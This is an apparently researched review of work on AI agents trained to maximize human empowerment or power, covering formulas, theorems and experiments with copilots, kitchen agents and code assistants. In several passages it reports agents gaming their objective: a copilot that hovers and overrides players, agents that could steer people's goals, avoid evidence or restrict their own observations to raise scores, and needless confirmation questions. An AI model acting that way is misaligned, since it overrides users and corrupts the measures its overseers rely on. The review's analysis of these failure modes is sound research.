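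These figures probably overstate how well the measures would agree elsewhere. Every outcome was somebody's possible goal, so nothing was equivalent to the useless switches. The interface was never swapped, and the person always knew what her actions would do. Adding influence over outcomes nobody wants, or swapping the interface, could reduce the agreement to zero. The correlation between empowerment and revelation also fell as the simulated world grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments have far more outcomes and actions than that.

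### Estimating the measures outside a simulation

An agent calculates individual power by asking what would happen if the person pursued goals that she may not have, so nobody can read it off a record of what she actually did. For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a different floor under goal revelation. It needs two averages from past interactions: P, the share in which the person reached the goal she was pursuing, and K, the number of possible goals that came true per interaction, whether she wanted them or not. With N goals, K/N is how often a goal would come true by chance. Revelation is then at least

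P · log₂(P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P) / (1 − K/N)).

Suppose there are ten possible goals, people reach the one they are pursuing 80% of the time, and two goals come true in an average interaction. The chance rate is then 20%, and the formula gives a lower bound of 1.2 bits. Unlike the lower bound from individual power, this one works when goals overlap. If it fell over the years, people might be losing influence over what the system does for them.

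The formula gives a positive result whether people succeed more or less often than chance. If people in the same example never reached the goal they were pursuing, it would still give 0.32 bits, so anyone using it has to check that P is above K/N. The formula also requires a record of what each person was trying to do, which companies rarely have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise using it only to monitor a system, because training a system to raise the number would make the number unreliable.

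They don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective on its own. Their guarantees apply to the modelled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. They also assume that the person, the agent and the observer can all see the full state of the world. A visitor at an unlabelled panel can see the whole panel, but doesn't know what the agent will do when she presses a button. The calculation reflects her ignorance only through the human model. An agent that measures her power this way will value labels only if the model predicts that she would read them and act differently.

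## Does maximizing human power lead an agent to communicate clearly?

An agent built to increase people's power would also communicate well, according to Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, although nothing in its objective mentions communication. Heitzig and Potham repeat the claim in their 2026 paper, which derives the objective more carefully. Both papers cite Reddy and colleagues' work on MIMI at this point. But MIMI can settle on a backward mapping, so the claim about power has to rest on the two papers' own results, which vary in strength:

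| Expected behaviour | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making binding commitments, such as labels on buttons | Proved | Theorem for one fully rational person |
| Asking for confirmation | Proved for a toy case | Formula for one error-prone person choosing between two actions |
| Limiting the number of options | Proved for a toy case | Formula for one error-prone person and a single list |
| Following social norms | Argued | Informal reasoning and a small example |
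| Improving the channels between people and the agent | Argued | Commitments and confirmations need such channels |
| Sharing useful information and teaching skills | Conjectured | Described as an intuition |

The full objective combines the power of everyone the agent affects at each moment into one number, which depends most on the people who have the least power. It then combines these numbers over time, giving less weight to later moments. If there is only one person and the agent considers only the present, the objective is her individual power, apart from a constant factor.

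The agent also maximizes this number only softly, in the Boltzmann-rational way, in case the measure leaves out something important. In the simplest version, an action that gives her one more bit of power than another is 2^β_r times as likely to be chosen, where β_r sets how strictly the agent maximizes. With β_r = 5, it is 32 times as likely.

### What labels are worth

Suppose the visitor at the tea-and-coffee panel never slips once she knows what the buttons do. With ζ again set to 2 and only the two drinks counted as goals, her individual power is still −1 bit without labels, and correct labels raise it to log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Her empowerment is 1 bit with or without labels.

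In the 2025 paper's version, the agent can also act without waiting for her. If it brews tea for everyone, she is certain to get tea and can't get coffee, which gives log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits. Labelled buttons therefore score highest, but working buttons without labels score lower than no choice at all. An agent that couldn't light the labels would brew tea whatever she pressed, because with ζ = 2, guaranteeing one kind of visitor their drink scores higher than giving both kinds an even chance of theirs.

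The visitor's reliability matters too. If she presses the right labelled button with probability p, her power is log₂(2p²), which is above zero only if p is more than about 71%. For a Boltzmann-rational visitor, that requires β above 0.88. Below that level, the agent would again brew one drink for everyone. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect the agent to offer labels only if it assumes people are rational enough to use them.

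### The commitment theorem

The 2026 paper generalizes the example. Its agent always takes the action that gives the person the most long-term power. At the start, the agent can also commit to any *pure policy*, a rule that fixes one action for each state. If it commits to the policy it would have followed anyway, the person has at least as much power as without the commitment, and usually more.

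The proof compares two copies of the world. The agent follows the same policy in both, but it has committed to that policy only in the first. Any plan the person might carry out has the same result in both copies. In the first, she knows what the agent will do and can choose the best plan for whatever goal she has, while in the second she has to choose based on what the agent might do. Her capability for every goal is therefore at least as high in the first copy, and so is her long-term power, which rises with each capability.

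Heitzig and Potham make the stronger claim that no other commitment would be better than this one, but their panel example contradicts it. If the visitor thinks each button is equally likely to make either drink, she presses at random, and the agent's best policy without a commitment is to brew tea for everyone. Committing to that policy gives her 0 bits, while committing to labelled buttons gives her 1. In the last step of the proof, Heitzig and Potham evaluate her other plans against the agent's original policy, when they needed to evaluate them against the other commitment. The rest of the proof still shows that some commitment is always at least as good as none, but it doesn't show which one the agent should make.

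Even that part depends on several premises, including that the commitment is binding. In the model, a commitment removes actions from the agent's list, so the agent can't go back on it. A lit label on a real machine doesn't remove any actions, and the theorem doesn't cover labels that might turn out to be false.

The person also has to believe the commitment and understand it. Heitzig and Potham assume that she considers any action possible unless the agent has ruled it out, and their proof also requires her to treat ruled-out actions as impossible. So when the agent commits to a complete policy, she knows all of it. They acknowledge that an agent usually can't convey every detail of a complicated policy. The theorem therefore gives the agent a reason to be predictable, but it assumes that the person will understand the message, and ensuring that she does is much of clear communication.

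She also has to be fully rational, since only then does an accurate belief guarantee a choice at least as good as any other belief would produce. The pilot who perceived only two thirds of her craft's tilt, for example, did better with an exaggerated display than with an accurate one. The person's goals also must not concern the commitment itself, because someone who wants the machine to remain free to surprise her loses something when it binds itself.

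Finally, the analysis assumes that there is only one person and that the agent's model of the world is correct. With several people, information that would help each of them alone can make them get in one another's way, as when everyone learns which queue is shortest and joins it. If the model leaves something out, a binding commitment can do harm. For example, if a machine's model doesn't include cups and it has committed to pouring coffee whenever someone presses COFFEE, it will pour even when there is no cup.

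Within these limits, the result addresses the backward mappings that MIMI and LIMIT allow. Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe commitments as a way to give commands meaning, because a word becomes an instruction once the agent has committed to responding to it in a certain way. The agent could equally well make the left or the right button brew tea, but the visitor will know which one it has chosen.

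### More goals than buttons

Most machines have fewer buttons than their users have possible goals. Suppose there are k buttons, and the agent can label each with one of its policies. If the visitor presses a button, the agent must follow the policy on its label. If she always presses the button that best suits her goal, her capability for that goal is the highest that any of the k policies gives her. An agent that cares about her immediate power looks for the k policies that together best serve all the goals on the list.

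There are usually too many possible policies to compare every combination. Heitzig and Potham suggest an approximation based on k-means clustering, a standard way to sort data into k groups:

1. Pick k goals at random and assign one to each button.
2. For each button, find the policy that gives the most power over the goals assigned to it.
3. Move every goal to the button whose policy serves it best.
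4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

Suppose a machine has two buttons and the list has four goals: something hot, something with caffeine, something cold and something with vitamin C. If the method starts with caffeine and vitamin C, it might choose coffee for the first button and chilled orange juice for the second. It then groups "something hot" with coffee and "something cold" with orange juice. The visitor can be sure of reaching any of the four goals, which gives her 2 bits. With buttons for coffee and tea, she could reach only two of the goals, which would give her 1 bit.

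This method determines what the labels should be about, but not how to word them. "Coffee" is short and familiar, while a policy that suits two hundred loosely related goals may have no short description. The calculation assumes that the visitor reads and understands every label, so it would rank that policy above a slightly less useful one that she could recognize at a glance. To account for her understanding, an agent would need a model of how people read labels, like the listener models in research on pragmatic inference.

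### When the agent asks for confirmation

People sometimes give the wrong order by mistake, and an agent can catch some of these errors by asking them to confirm. In the 2026 paper's model, a person wants either action A or action B and makes the wrong choice at each step with probability ε. The agent commits in advance to a number k and acts once she has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. If she fails to confirm at any point, they start again.

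She gets what she wants in a round if she makes no mistakes, which has probability p = (1 − ε)^k. She gets the wrong action if she is wrong every time, with probability ε^k. Otherwise the round ends without a result, with probability q = 1 − p − ε^k. If each step multiplies the value of success by her patience γ, her capability for either goal is

C = γ^k · p / (1 − γ^k · q).

With a patience of 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, the results are:

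| Confirmations | Chance of getting the right action in the end | Average number of steps | Capability | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 1.0 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| One | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| Two | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |

One confirmation is best, because a second prevents few mistakes and takes longer. Asking more often doesn't always make sense for people who make more mistakes, since they also fail to confirm correct orders. At the same level of patience, the best number of confirmations under the formula is zero at an error rate of 1%, one at 10%, two at 30%, and one again at 48%. An agent that maximized empowerment would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for human mistakes.

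The exact number of confirmations depends on small modelling choices. The 2025 version by Heitzig and Potham gives two for the same patience and error rate, because it discounts the time spent on failed rounds but not on the successful one. The preference for one confirmation is also weak. With β_r = 5, an agent that maximizes softly would be only about 2.2 times as likely to ask for one confirmation as for none, and 6% more likely to ask for one than for two.

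Asking a person to confirm a request catches only the mistakes they wouldn't repeat. Someone who has confused the names of two drinks will confirm the wrong one every time, so asking only delays the wrong drink.

The formula assumes an agent that cares only about the present, so it leaves out another reason to ask. The visitor has nearly one bit of power while the choice is open, but in this example she has none once the machine has brewed her tea. An agent that also cares about her later power therefore gains by keeping the choice open. Heitzig and Potham regard this as useful caution before irreversible actions, and they expect the agent to obey eventually, because otherwise she couldn't reach the goal at all. But the agent has the same incentive when it is only making tea, and it could ask questions that mainly delay the result.

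The model also counts the time a confirmation takes but not the effort. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) had 32 people give spoken instructions to a robot in simulated grocery and medical tasks, where errors would matter more in the medical one. Before acting, the robot told half of them what it had understood. These people rated their communication effort higher than the other half did, though the difference was slightly smaller in the medical task. The paper's standard errors for these two effects are implausibly small for 32 people, so the ratings are weak evidence. In interviews, however, participants also said that answering each confirming question took extra effort, even when the robot had understood correctly.

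Zhang and colleagues conclude that people valued sharing the effort with the robot, at a level that suited the stakes. People didn't simply want less communication. In the medical task, one person whose robot acted without confirming checked that the robot knew where the powder was before asking for it.

Heitzig and Potham's formula could account for this effort by treating each step as a longer delay. If every step reduced the value of success by 10% instead of 1%, capability would be 0.81 without a confirmation and 0.77 with one, so the agent would do better not to ask. REVOIR accounts for the effort more directly by subtracting a penalty for each question from its expected benefit.

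### How many options to offer

Each option on a menu puts another goal within reach, but it also gives the person another way to slip. Suppose a menu has k options, each of which satisfies a different goal, and the person is Boltzmann-rational. She picks the right option with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

and her individual power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that comes to about six options. An agent that maximized empowerment would add options without limit.

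Heitzig and Potham conclude that their agent wouldn't overwhelm people. But with six options, this visitor gets what she wants only 60% of the time, compared with 88% with two. If she chose more carefully, the agent would offer a longer menu, so she wouldn't succeed more often. With β = 3, the best menu has about 19 options and she succeeds 53% of the time. With ζ = 2, the success rate at the best length approaches one half as β grows. A designer who wanted fewer mistakes could raise ζ. At ζ = 3, a visitor with β = 2 gets three options and succeeds 79% of the time.

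The longer menu is easier to defend if all six goals are equally common. With two options, four of the six kinds of visitor can't get what they want, so 29% of visitors succeed. With six options, 60% do. The right menu length therefore depends on how common each goal is, which this agent deliberately doesn't estimate.

The theorem considers only a single list, but the objective also rewards better organization. If a visitor with β = 2 chooses among four drinks on one screen, she gets the right one 71% of the time and has 1.02 bits of power. If she first chooses between two groups and then between two drinks, picking at each stage according to her chance of success, she gets the right one 75% of the time and has 1.18 bits, before any discount for the extra step. The clearer presentation gives her more power in this example, so the agent has a reason to prefer it.

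### How much is built in?

The 2026 paper's introduction describes commitments as emerging from the objective instead of being imposed separately. Its conclusion says, more cautiously, that some of the agent's incentives are "directly baked into the metric".

The 2025 version gives the agent an incentive to commit through its model of humans. People in that model judge each of their own actions by the worst thing the agent could still do in response. Removing one of the agent's possible actions can't make the worst case worse, so any commitment leaves their expectations the same or better. Heitzig and Potham list this incentive as a requirement for their design, and they say they made the worst-case assumption to provide it, "not for realism."

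The panel example doesn't need such a pessimistic visitor. If she expects the worst, she assigns both unlabelled buttons a value of 0, since either could bring the wrong drink. If she averages over what the agent might do, both have a value of 0.5. In either case she has no reason to prefer one button, so she presses at random. What matters is whether she knows the agent's plan without labels, and whether labels would inform her. With working buttons and no slips, three human models give these results:

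| The visitor, according to the human model | Power without labels | Power with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the agent's plan, but can read labels | −1 bit | 1 bit |
| Already predicts what each button will do | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Doesn't know the agent's plan and can't read labels | −1 bit | −1 bit |

The agent has a reason to light the labels only in the first case, so its incentive depends on the model of the human as well as the objective. Any argument for communicating with people has to assume something about how they will respond, and most people can read a label, so this dependence isn't a flaw in itself. But the result is doubtful when designers choose the assumption for the behaviour it produces rather than its accuracy, as in the 2025 version.

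The strength of the incentive also depends on how accurately the agent models people. Suppose the visitor can try the other button after getting the wrong drink, and each attempt multiplies the value of success by 0.9. Her capability for either drink is then 0.855 without labels and 0.9 with them, so labels add only 0.15 bits, compared with 2 bits when she had a single attempt. An agent whose model overlooked people's ability to learn by trial would put far too much effort into labelling.

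An appendix to the 2026 paper gives an example of a more detailed human model, in which people act partly out of habit and partly Boltzmann-rationally, with a β that can vary between situations. This gives the agent an incentive to create situations where people choose more reliably. For instance, if larger print raised the visitor's β from 2 to 4, her power on the labelled panel would increase from 0.63 to 0.95 bits. The agent could have the same incentive to use clear wording and layout, as long as the model predicted their effect correctly.

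The agent's model of people also includes their social norms. In an example from the 2025 paper, an agent and a person are driving towards each other. If people have no habit of keeping to one side, the agent does best to commit to either side, because the person can then match it. If people usually drive on the right, committing to the right is better, since some will keep to that side out of habit whatever the agent announces. Similarly, if most people expect the left-hand tap to run hot, an agent that controls the taps has a reason to follow that convention. Following a convention lets the agent communicate without sending a message, but only if it has learned the right convention.

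Heitzig and Potham warn that training errors could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. For example, an agent whose model exaggerated how well people understand its labels would calculate that they had a lot of power even while they were pressing the wrong buttons.

### Information and teaching

An agent that makes a commitment tells people what it will do, but much of what they need to know is about the rest of the world, such as whether the milk is fresh or which cupboard the cups are in. The commitment theorem doesn't apply to such facts, because revealing them doesn't restrict the agent's later actions. Heitzig and Potham offer only their intuition that the agent would share useful information and teach people skills.

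A similar proof would probably work for one fully rational person who believes what she hears. True information can't reduce the expected value of her best choice, just as a free answer can't reduce the value of an agent's. The result would be weaker for people who make mistakes, or for groups whose members affect one another. Heitzig and Potham accept that in some such cases, false beliefs could leave people with more power by their measure.

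The case for teaching is weaker. Teaching the visitor to make her own tea takes time, and if the machine reliably makes it for her, the lesson doesn't raise her capability for tea unless she might one day have to manage without the machine. Heitzig and Potham say that discouraging dependence on the agent would take an extra adjustment, such as making the agent assume that it could break down or start acting at random. The objective still favours teaching her things that the agent can't do for her, or that help her use it.

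Teaching can also change what people want. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that it is hard to separate informing people from manipulating them, because human goals are unsettled and open to influence. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows goals to change, but it does not specify which changes are legitimate.

### Between guessing the goal and ignoring it

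In the middle course that Heitzig and Potham suggest, the agent would weight each goal in the formula for individual power by b(g), its current belief that the person has that goal. This replaces the plain sum with

Σ b(g) · C(s, g)^ζ.

If the weights are equal and never change, this measure ranks situations exactly as individual power does. As one goal's weight approaches 1, the agent behaves more and more like an assistant that serves that goal. In an example about dividing resources between two people, the 2025 paper used fixed weights to allow for some goals being more plausible than others. The agent still split the resources equally.

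Suppose the visitor at the drinks panel has β = 2 and the agent gives tea a weight of b. Brewing tea at once scores b, because it satisfies everyone who wants tea and nobody else. Obeying the labelled buttons scores 0.88², or about 0.78, whatever b is. The agent therefore stops offering the choice once its belief in tea exceeds 78%, even though labelled buttons would give the right drink to 88% of visitors. This happens because the exponent lowers the buttons' score by more than the 12% chance that the visitor presses the wrong one. With ζ = 1, the agent would keep the buttons until its belief reached 88%. So if an agent has learned weights, a preference for reliability can make it override people sooner.

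Designers could adjust how quickly the agent learns and how quickly it "unlearns" by letting its weights drift back towards equality. If an agent with a 95% belief in tea moved halfway back to even odds before acting, its weight for tea would be 72.5%, and it would keep the buttons. The drift would also partly protect against overconfidence when people's goals change or the human model is wrong.

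The two halves of this approach could support each other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much events reveal about people's goals, and this bound rises with individual power. Lighting the labels would therefore give the visitor control and make her presses informative. An agent with learned weights can use that information, but an agent without beliefs can't.

Learned weights also bring back the problems of goal inference, including the danger that the true goal isn't on the list. And they could let the agent raise its score without helping anyone. If the machine makes tea reliably and coffee badly, the score goes up whenever the agent gives more weight to people wanting tea, so the agent could gain by steering people towards tea or by avoiding evidence that they want coffee. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on a related problem, in which an agent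 that maximizes capability manipulates the choice of goals it is scored on.

An appendix to the 2026 paper outlines another compromise. The agent would infer and pursue the goal of the person it works for, as in an assistance game, but would avoid any action it expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. It would have no reason to add labels to a panel just to increase people's power, though the restriction on reducing power could stop it from removing labels that people rely on. Heitzig and Potham present both compromises as ideas for further work and haven't analysed how either would affect communication.

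## What have agents trained to empower others done in experiments?

Experiments with agents trained to empower others have mostly tested practical help, such as moving boxes, steadying a spacecraft or finishing a line of code, rather than the clear communication that Heitzig and Potham expect from such agents. Of six such experiments published between 2020 and 2025, only one gave the agents a dedicated message channel, and it had no human participants.

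### Clearing a path without guessing the goal

An agent can help someone who is boxed in without working out where she wants to go. In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for raising a person's empowerment, in addition to any ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions.

In their first test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side of her. She always headed straight for her goal. The agent could see her and the blocks but not the goal, and it could move a block to a neighbouring free space. To estimate her empowerment, it simulated 1,000 possible courses of events and took the logarithm of the number of different arrangements in which she and the blocks ended up. Du and colleagues compared it with agents that inferred her goal from her movements, over 100 trials with randomly placed goals:

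| Agent | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from a list of two that includes it | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from a list of two that omits it | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, treating every space as possible | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |

When the list was short and correct, goal inference got the person to her goal in about half as many steps as empowerment did. Goal inference failed when the agent was mistaken or unsure about her goal and put a block on top of it. She then waited beside the block, so the agent had no further movement to learn from, and nothing changed until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. An empowering agent would move the block, because it takes up a space she could otherwise reach. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

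But the person in this test couldn't speak. If she could have said "not there", the goal-inferring agent could have recovered too. The result shows the weakness of inferring goals from movement alone, which an agent that asks questions might not share. The gap was also smaller in an easier version, where two blocks trapped the person in a corner and goal inference succeeded in at least 90% of trials even with a bad list.

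### The copilot that hovered

Du and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, the spacecraft game that MIMI's inventors also used. A copilot could replace the player's thruster commands with its own. It received the craft's state and the player's last 20 commands, but not the landing site's location. Its training still rewarded landing in the right place, so the goal influenced what it learned. One version also received a bonus for the player's empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long during play, so the researchers used a rough substitute. From each state, they simulated ten random flights and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied.

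Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 compared with 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They felt more in control (4.7 compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Players said the copilot steadied and slowed the craft but left them less control over the sideways thrusters.

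Tests with simulated pilots suggest that an empowering copilot helps pilots who often give wrong commands more than pilots who are slow to change their commands. A pilot that gave a wrong command 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of attempts alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowering one. A pilot that was slow to change its commands landed about as often with either copilot (38.4% with the ordinary one and 37.3% with the empowering one).

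The copilot's behavior depended critically on the weight of the bonus, which the researchers set at 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and in some cases it prevented landing altogether. The substitute measure helps explain this, because a craft in the air can still reach many positions and one on the ground can't. The simulated flights also show where the craft could go regardless of who is steering, so a copilot can score well while ignoring the player. This behavior illustrates the objection raised against Cannell's argument, that people acquire options in order to use them. A copilot that never let anyone land would score worse on individual power, because the player could then reach no landing site, but an agent that values her later power would still have some reason to delay landing.

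The copilot received the player's commands but couldn't show her what it was about to do. She had to learn how it behaved by playing with it across 50 attempts.

### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Random simulations become a poor guide when a situation has many moving parts. They also give credit for influence that the person would never use. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead maximize *effective empowerment*, which depends on how the person actually behaves. For a state s, an action a and a later state s⁺, it is

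I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ].

The later state is the state at a randomly chosen future moment, with nearer moments more likely to be chosen. An action that makes this state twice as probable contributes 1 bit. The agent maximizes the discounted total over time, so it has a reason to bring about situations where the person's actions will have more effect on what happens later.

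This measure can give odd results for labels. A visitor who always presses the nearer of two unlabelled buttons on a drinks machine has no effective empowerment, because her action never varies. If half of all visitors want tea, labels would raise it to one bit. But if visitors already press at random, it is one bit without labels, and an agent would gain nothing by lighting the labels. In both cases, swapped labels would score as well as correct ones.

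Myers and colleagues estimate the ratio in the formula with contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, much as MIMI's were trained. One network learns which later states go with a given state, the person's action and the agent's action. Another learns which go with the state and the agent's action alone. The agent's reward is the difference between the two networks' scores, which measures how much the person's action helps to predict what happens later.

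Myers and colleagues also prove that when the agent looks far enough ahead, the square root of its reward, effective empowerment, is at most β/e times people's average reward, where e is about 2.72. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees people at least some reward. The proof assumes that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that people are Boltzmann-rational. The last assumption excludes a visitor who trusts swapped labels, because she would choose the worse button more often.

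The first experiment repeated the block-moving test with up to ten blocks. With two blocks, the new method did as well in the end as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an agent that moved at random. The second used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and serve dishes together. The agent helped a simulated player that had learned by imitation, and earned these average scores:

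| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the player's reward | Du and colleagues | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The agent trained to empower others outperformed the baselines in all three kitchens, but the baselines were weak. Random actions did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and far better in the third.

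One episode in the ring-shaped kitchen came close to communication. The agent waited until the simulated player had put an onion into an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Her choice of pot worked like an instruction because the agent had learned to do whatever gave her last action an effect. But the two exchanged no messages, and the player wasn't trying to tell the agent anything.

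Myers and colleagues tested their agents only with simulated people, and real people may behave differently. They also warn that an agent that can restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping anyone.

### A key, a door and one person

The experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper used individual power instead of empowerment. A simulated person stood behind a locked door on a small grid, and only the agent could fetch the key. Every open cell counted as a possible goal for the person. The agent first learned how she would walk to each one. It then kept this model of her fixed and learned by trial and error which of its own actions gave her more power.

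In all five training runs, the agent picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the doorway. Its reward had no terms for keys, doors or standing aside. Moving away increased its reward because an agent in the doorway blocks access to every goal on the other side.

This is a proof of concept, with one simulated person and no other method for comparison. It also can't show that individual power is a better objective than empowerment, because both favour opening the door. If opening it doubled the number of cells she could be sure of reaching from 10 to 20, both measures would rise by one bit, ignoring delays. The two would differ only if the agent could also offer her useless choices or mislead her.

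The agent did not send messages, make commitments or confirm orders, so the experiment did not test the behaviours most relevant to communication. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

### Writing only the obvious part

Programmers who use AI assistants sometimes accept a long block of code and then have to repair the one part that rests on a wrong guess. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to stop before that part. Their method, Empower, uses a collection of finished programs and needs no ratings or live users:

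1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely the next piece of text is, then the one after it, and so on, and multiply the probabilities.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold of 2^(−η).
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

Suppose a programmer has typed the start of a loop. The next three pieces of text close the bracket and begin a new line, and they have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. The fourth begins the instructions inside the loop and has a probability of 0.3. The combined probability is 0.92 after three pieces and 0.28 after four. Setting η = 0.32 puts the threshold at about 0.80, so the assistant learns to finish the line and leave the next one to the programmer.

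The connection with empowerment is that a person's next words can't carry more information about the rest of the program than there is uncertainty about those words. If her next words are almost certain, writing them gives her hardly any influence, so the assistant may as well do it. But a choice can be hard to predict without being important. Whether she calls a variable "total" or "result" changes a lot of later text but not what the program does. The assistant may therefore stop for trivial choices as well as important ones, much as an empowerment maximizer would value the useless switches on the toggle board.

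In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) of its own. The same model had written the 4,138 programs used for training, so the assistant learned from its future partner's style. These are the shares of 554 problems solved when Google's Gemma-3-27B played the programmer:

| Assistant model | Empower | Best alternative |
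|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The alternatives to the assistant trained to empower people included untrained assistants and ones trained to continue for a fixed number of tokens. Some of these alternatives were trained on the same programs as the empowering assistant, so its gain came largely from choosing where to stop.

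The results varied more between assistants when Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer. Empower scored 28.2% against 17.0% for the best alternative with the Llama assistant, but only 21.8% against 19.8% with the smaller Qwen assistant. The paper's summary reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, but that figure roughly matches the improvement with the Llama assistant alone, 28.2% compared with 9.7%. The improvements with the two Qwen assistants were 31% and 72%.

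Ellis and colleagues also used a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. A correct program scores 0.999 to the power of n, where n is 0.1 times the number of tokens she read plus 0.5 times the number she wrote. If she read 400 tokens and wrote 200, n is 140 and the score is 0.87. Empower did best on this measure too, with every combination of models. The score counts the effort of reading, which most measures of empowerment ignore.

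Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and a baseline on one of two small programming tasks, without being told which was which. The baseline was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The threshold was much looser than in the simulations (η = 4, or a combined probability of about 6%) because people in a pilot study had preferred this setting.

| Measure | Empower | Rival |
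|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These differences were statistically significant where the researchers tested them. Participants rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant in 61% of cases, which could easily be chance. Based on the averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the rival. People seem to have liked Empower because it interrupted them less and left less to repair, rather than because it did more of the work. Some of that benefit may come simply from shorter suggestions. In the simulations, Empower still solved more problems when compared with an even shorter fixed limit, but the human study did not include that comparison.

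### Does stopping count as communication?

A drinks machine could fill the cup with hot water, which both tea and coffee need, and then wait. This leaves the choice to the visitor, but she can't tell from the pause alone which button makes tea, or even that the machine is waiting for her.

An assistant that stops in the middle of a program leaves the programmer in a similar position. If she knew the training rule, she could infer from the stop that the text so far was fairly predictable and the next part is not. But Empower's training doesn't model what she will infer or reward the assistant when she infers correctly. Survey participants reported which assistant they preferred and how relevant its suggestions were, but not why they thought a suggestion had ended where it did.

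Stopping can still meet part of the standard for clear communication, because that standard covers what the receiver does as well as what she believes. If the assistant stops so that the programmer will make the next decision, the stop succeeds whenever she makes it. The smaller amount of deleted text is consistent with this, but it could also be explained by the assistant writing less.

A user can learn more from a question than from the agent stopping. Someone who is asked "Should the list be in ascending or descending order?" learns the options, even if she had not realized there was a choice. Ellis and colleagues chose not to have their agent ask questions because questions interrupt people and can become a burden. Stopping avoids that burden for an experienced programmer, who can see what is missing and supply it. It helps a beginner much less, because she may need to know the options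 before she can choose one.

### Rewarding agents for responding to each other

The one experiment with a message channel involved two artificial agents. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, were trying to fix a common fault in agents that train together. Each learns to expect what its partner usually does, and stops paying attention to what the partner is actually doing. Their remedy is a bonus for *transfer empowerment*, the most information that one agent's action could carry about the other agent's next action:

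max I(A′ ; A | s),

where A is the first agent's action, A′ is the second agent's reaction, and the maximum is over all the ways the first agent might act.

The maximum matters because it measures how the second agent would respond to signals that the first may never send. An earlier method, called social influence, measured the information that actions actually carried, so it could reward agents for varying their behaviour even after they had found the best thing to do. A neural network estimates transfer empowerment by predicting the first agent's action from the second's reaction. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the estimate.

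In the experiments, a speaker had information about the target, and a listener could move around a flat space with several landmarks. At each of 100 steps, the speaker sent a symbol and the listener moved in one of four directions or stayed still. Both lost points according to the listener's squared distance from the target. The researchers made the task harder in stages:

- With three coloured landmarks and three symbols, the speaker only needs one symbol per colour.
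- With six unmarked landmarks and five symbols, there are too few symbols to name every landmark. A better code tells the listener which way to move, so the speaker has to keep track of where the listener is.
- The hardest version adds six obstacles and a penalty for hitting them.

Van der Heiden and colleagues conclude that the bonus improved on existing training methods in these tasks. It can't produce a correct code by itself, though. In the first task, a listener that makes a different move after each of the three symbols gives the speaker 1.58 bits of transfer empowerment, even if every move is away from the target. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't indicate whether a reaction is good. The shared penalty for distance does, so the goal was built into these agents' training.

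The idea could still be useful for an agent that helps people. If a listener reacts reliably to each symbol, the speaker can use the symbols to direct it, much as a commitment to respond to a button gives the button meaning. But the experiment tested only whether another trained agent could use the symbols, and a person might find them as hard to understand as other invented codes.

### Helping one person at another's expense

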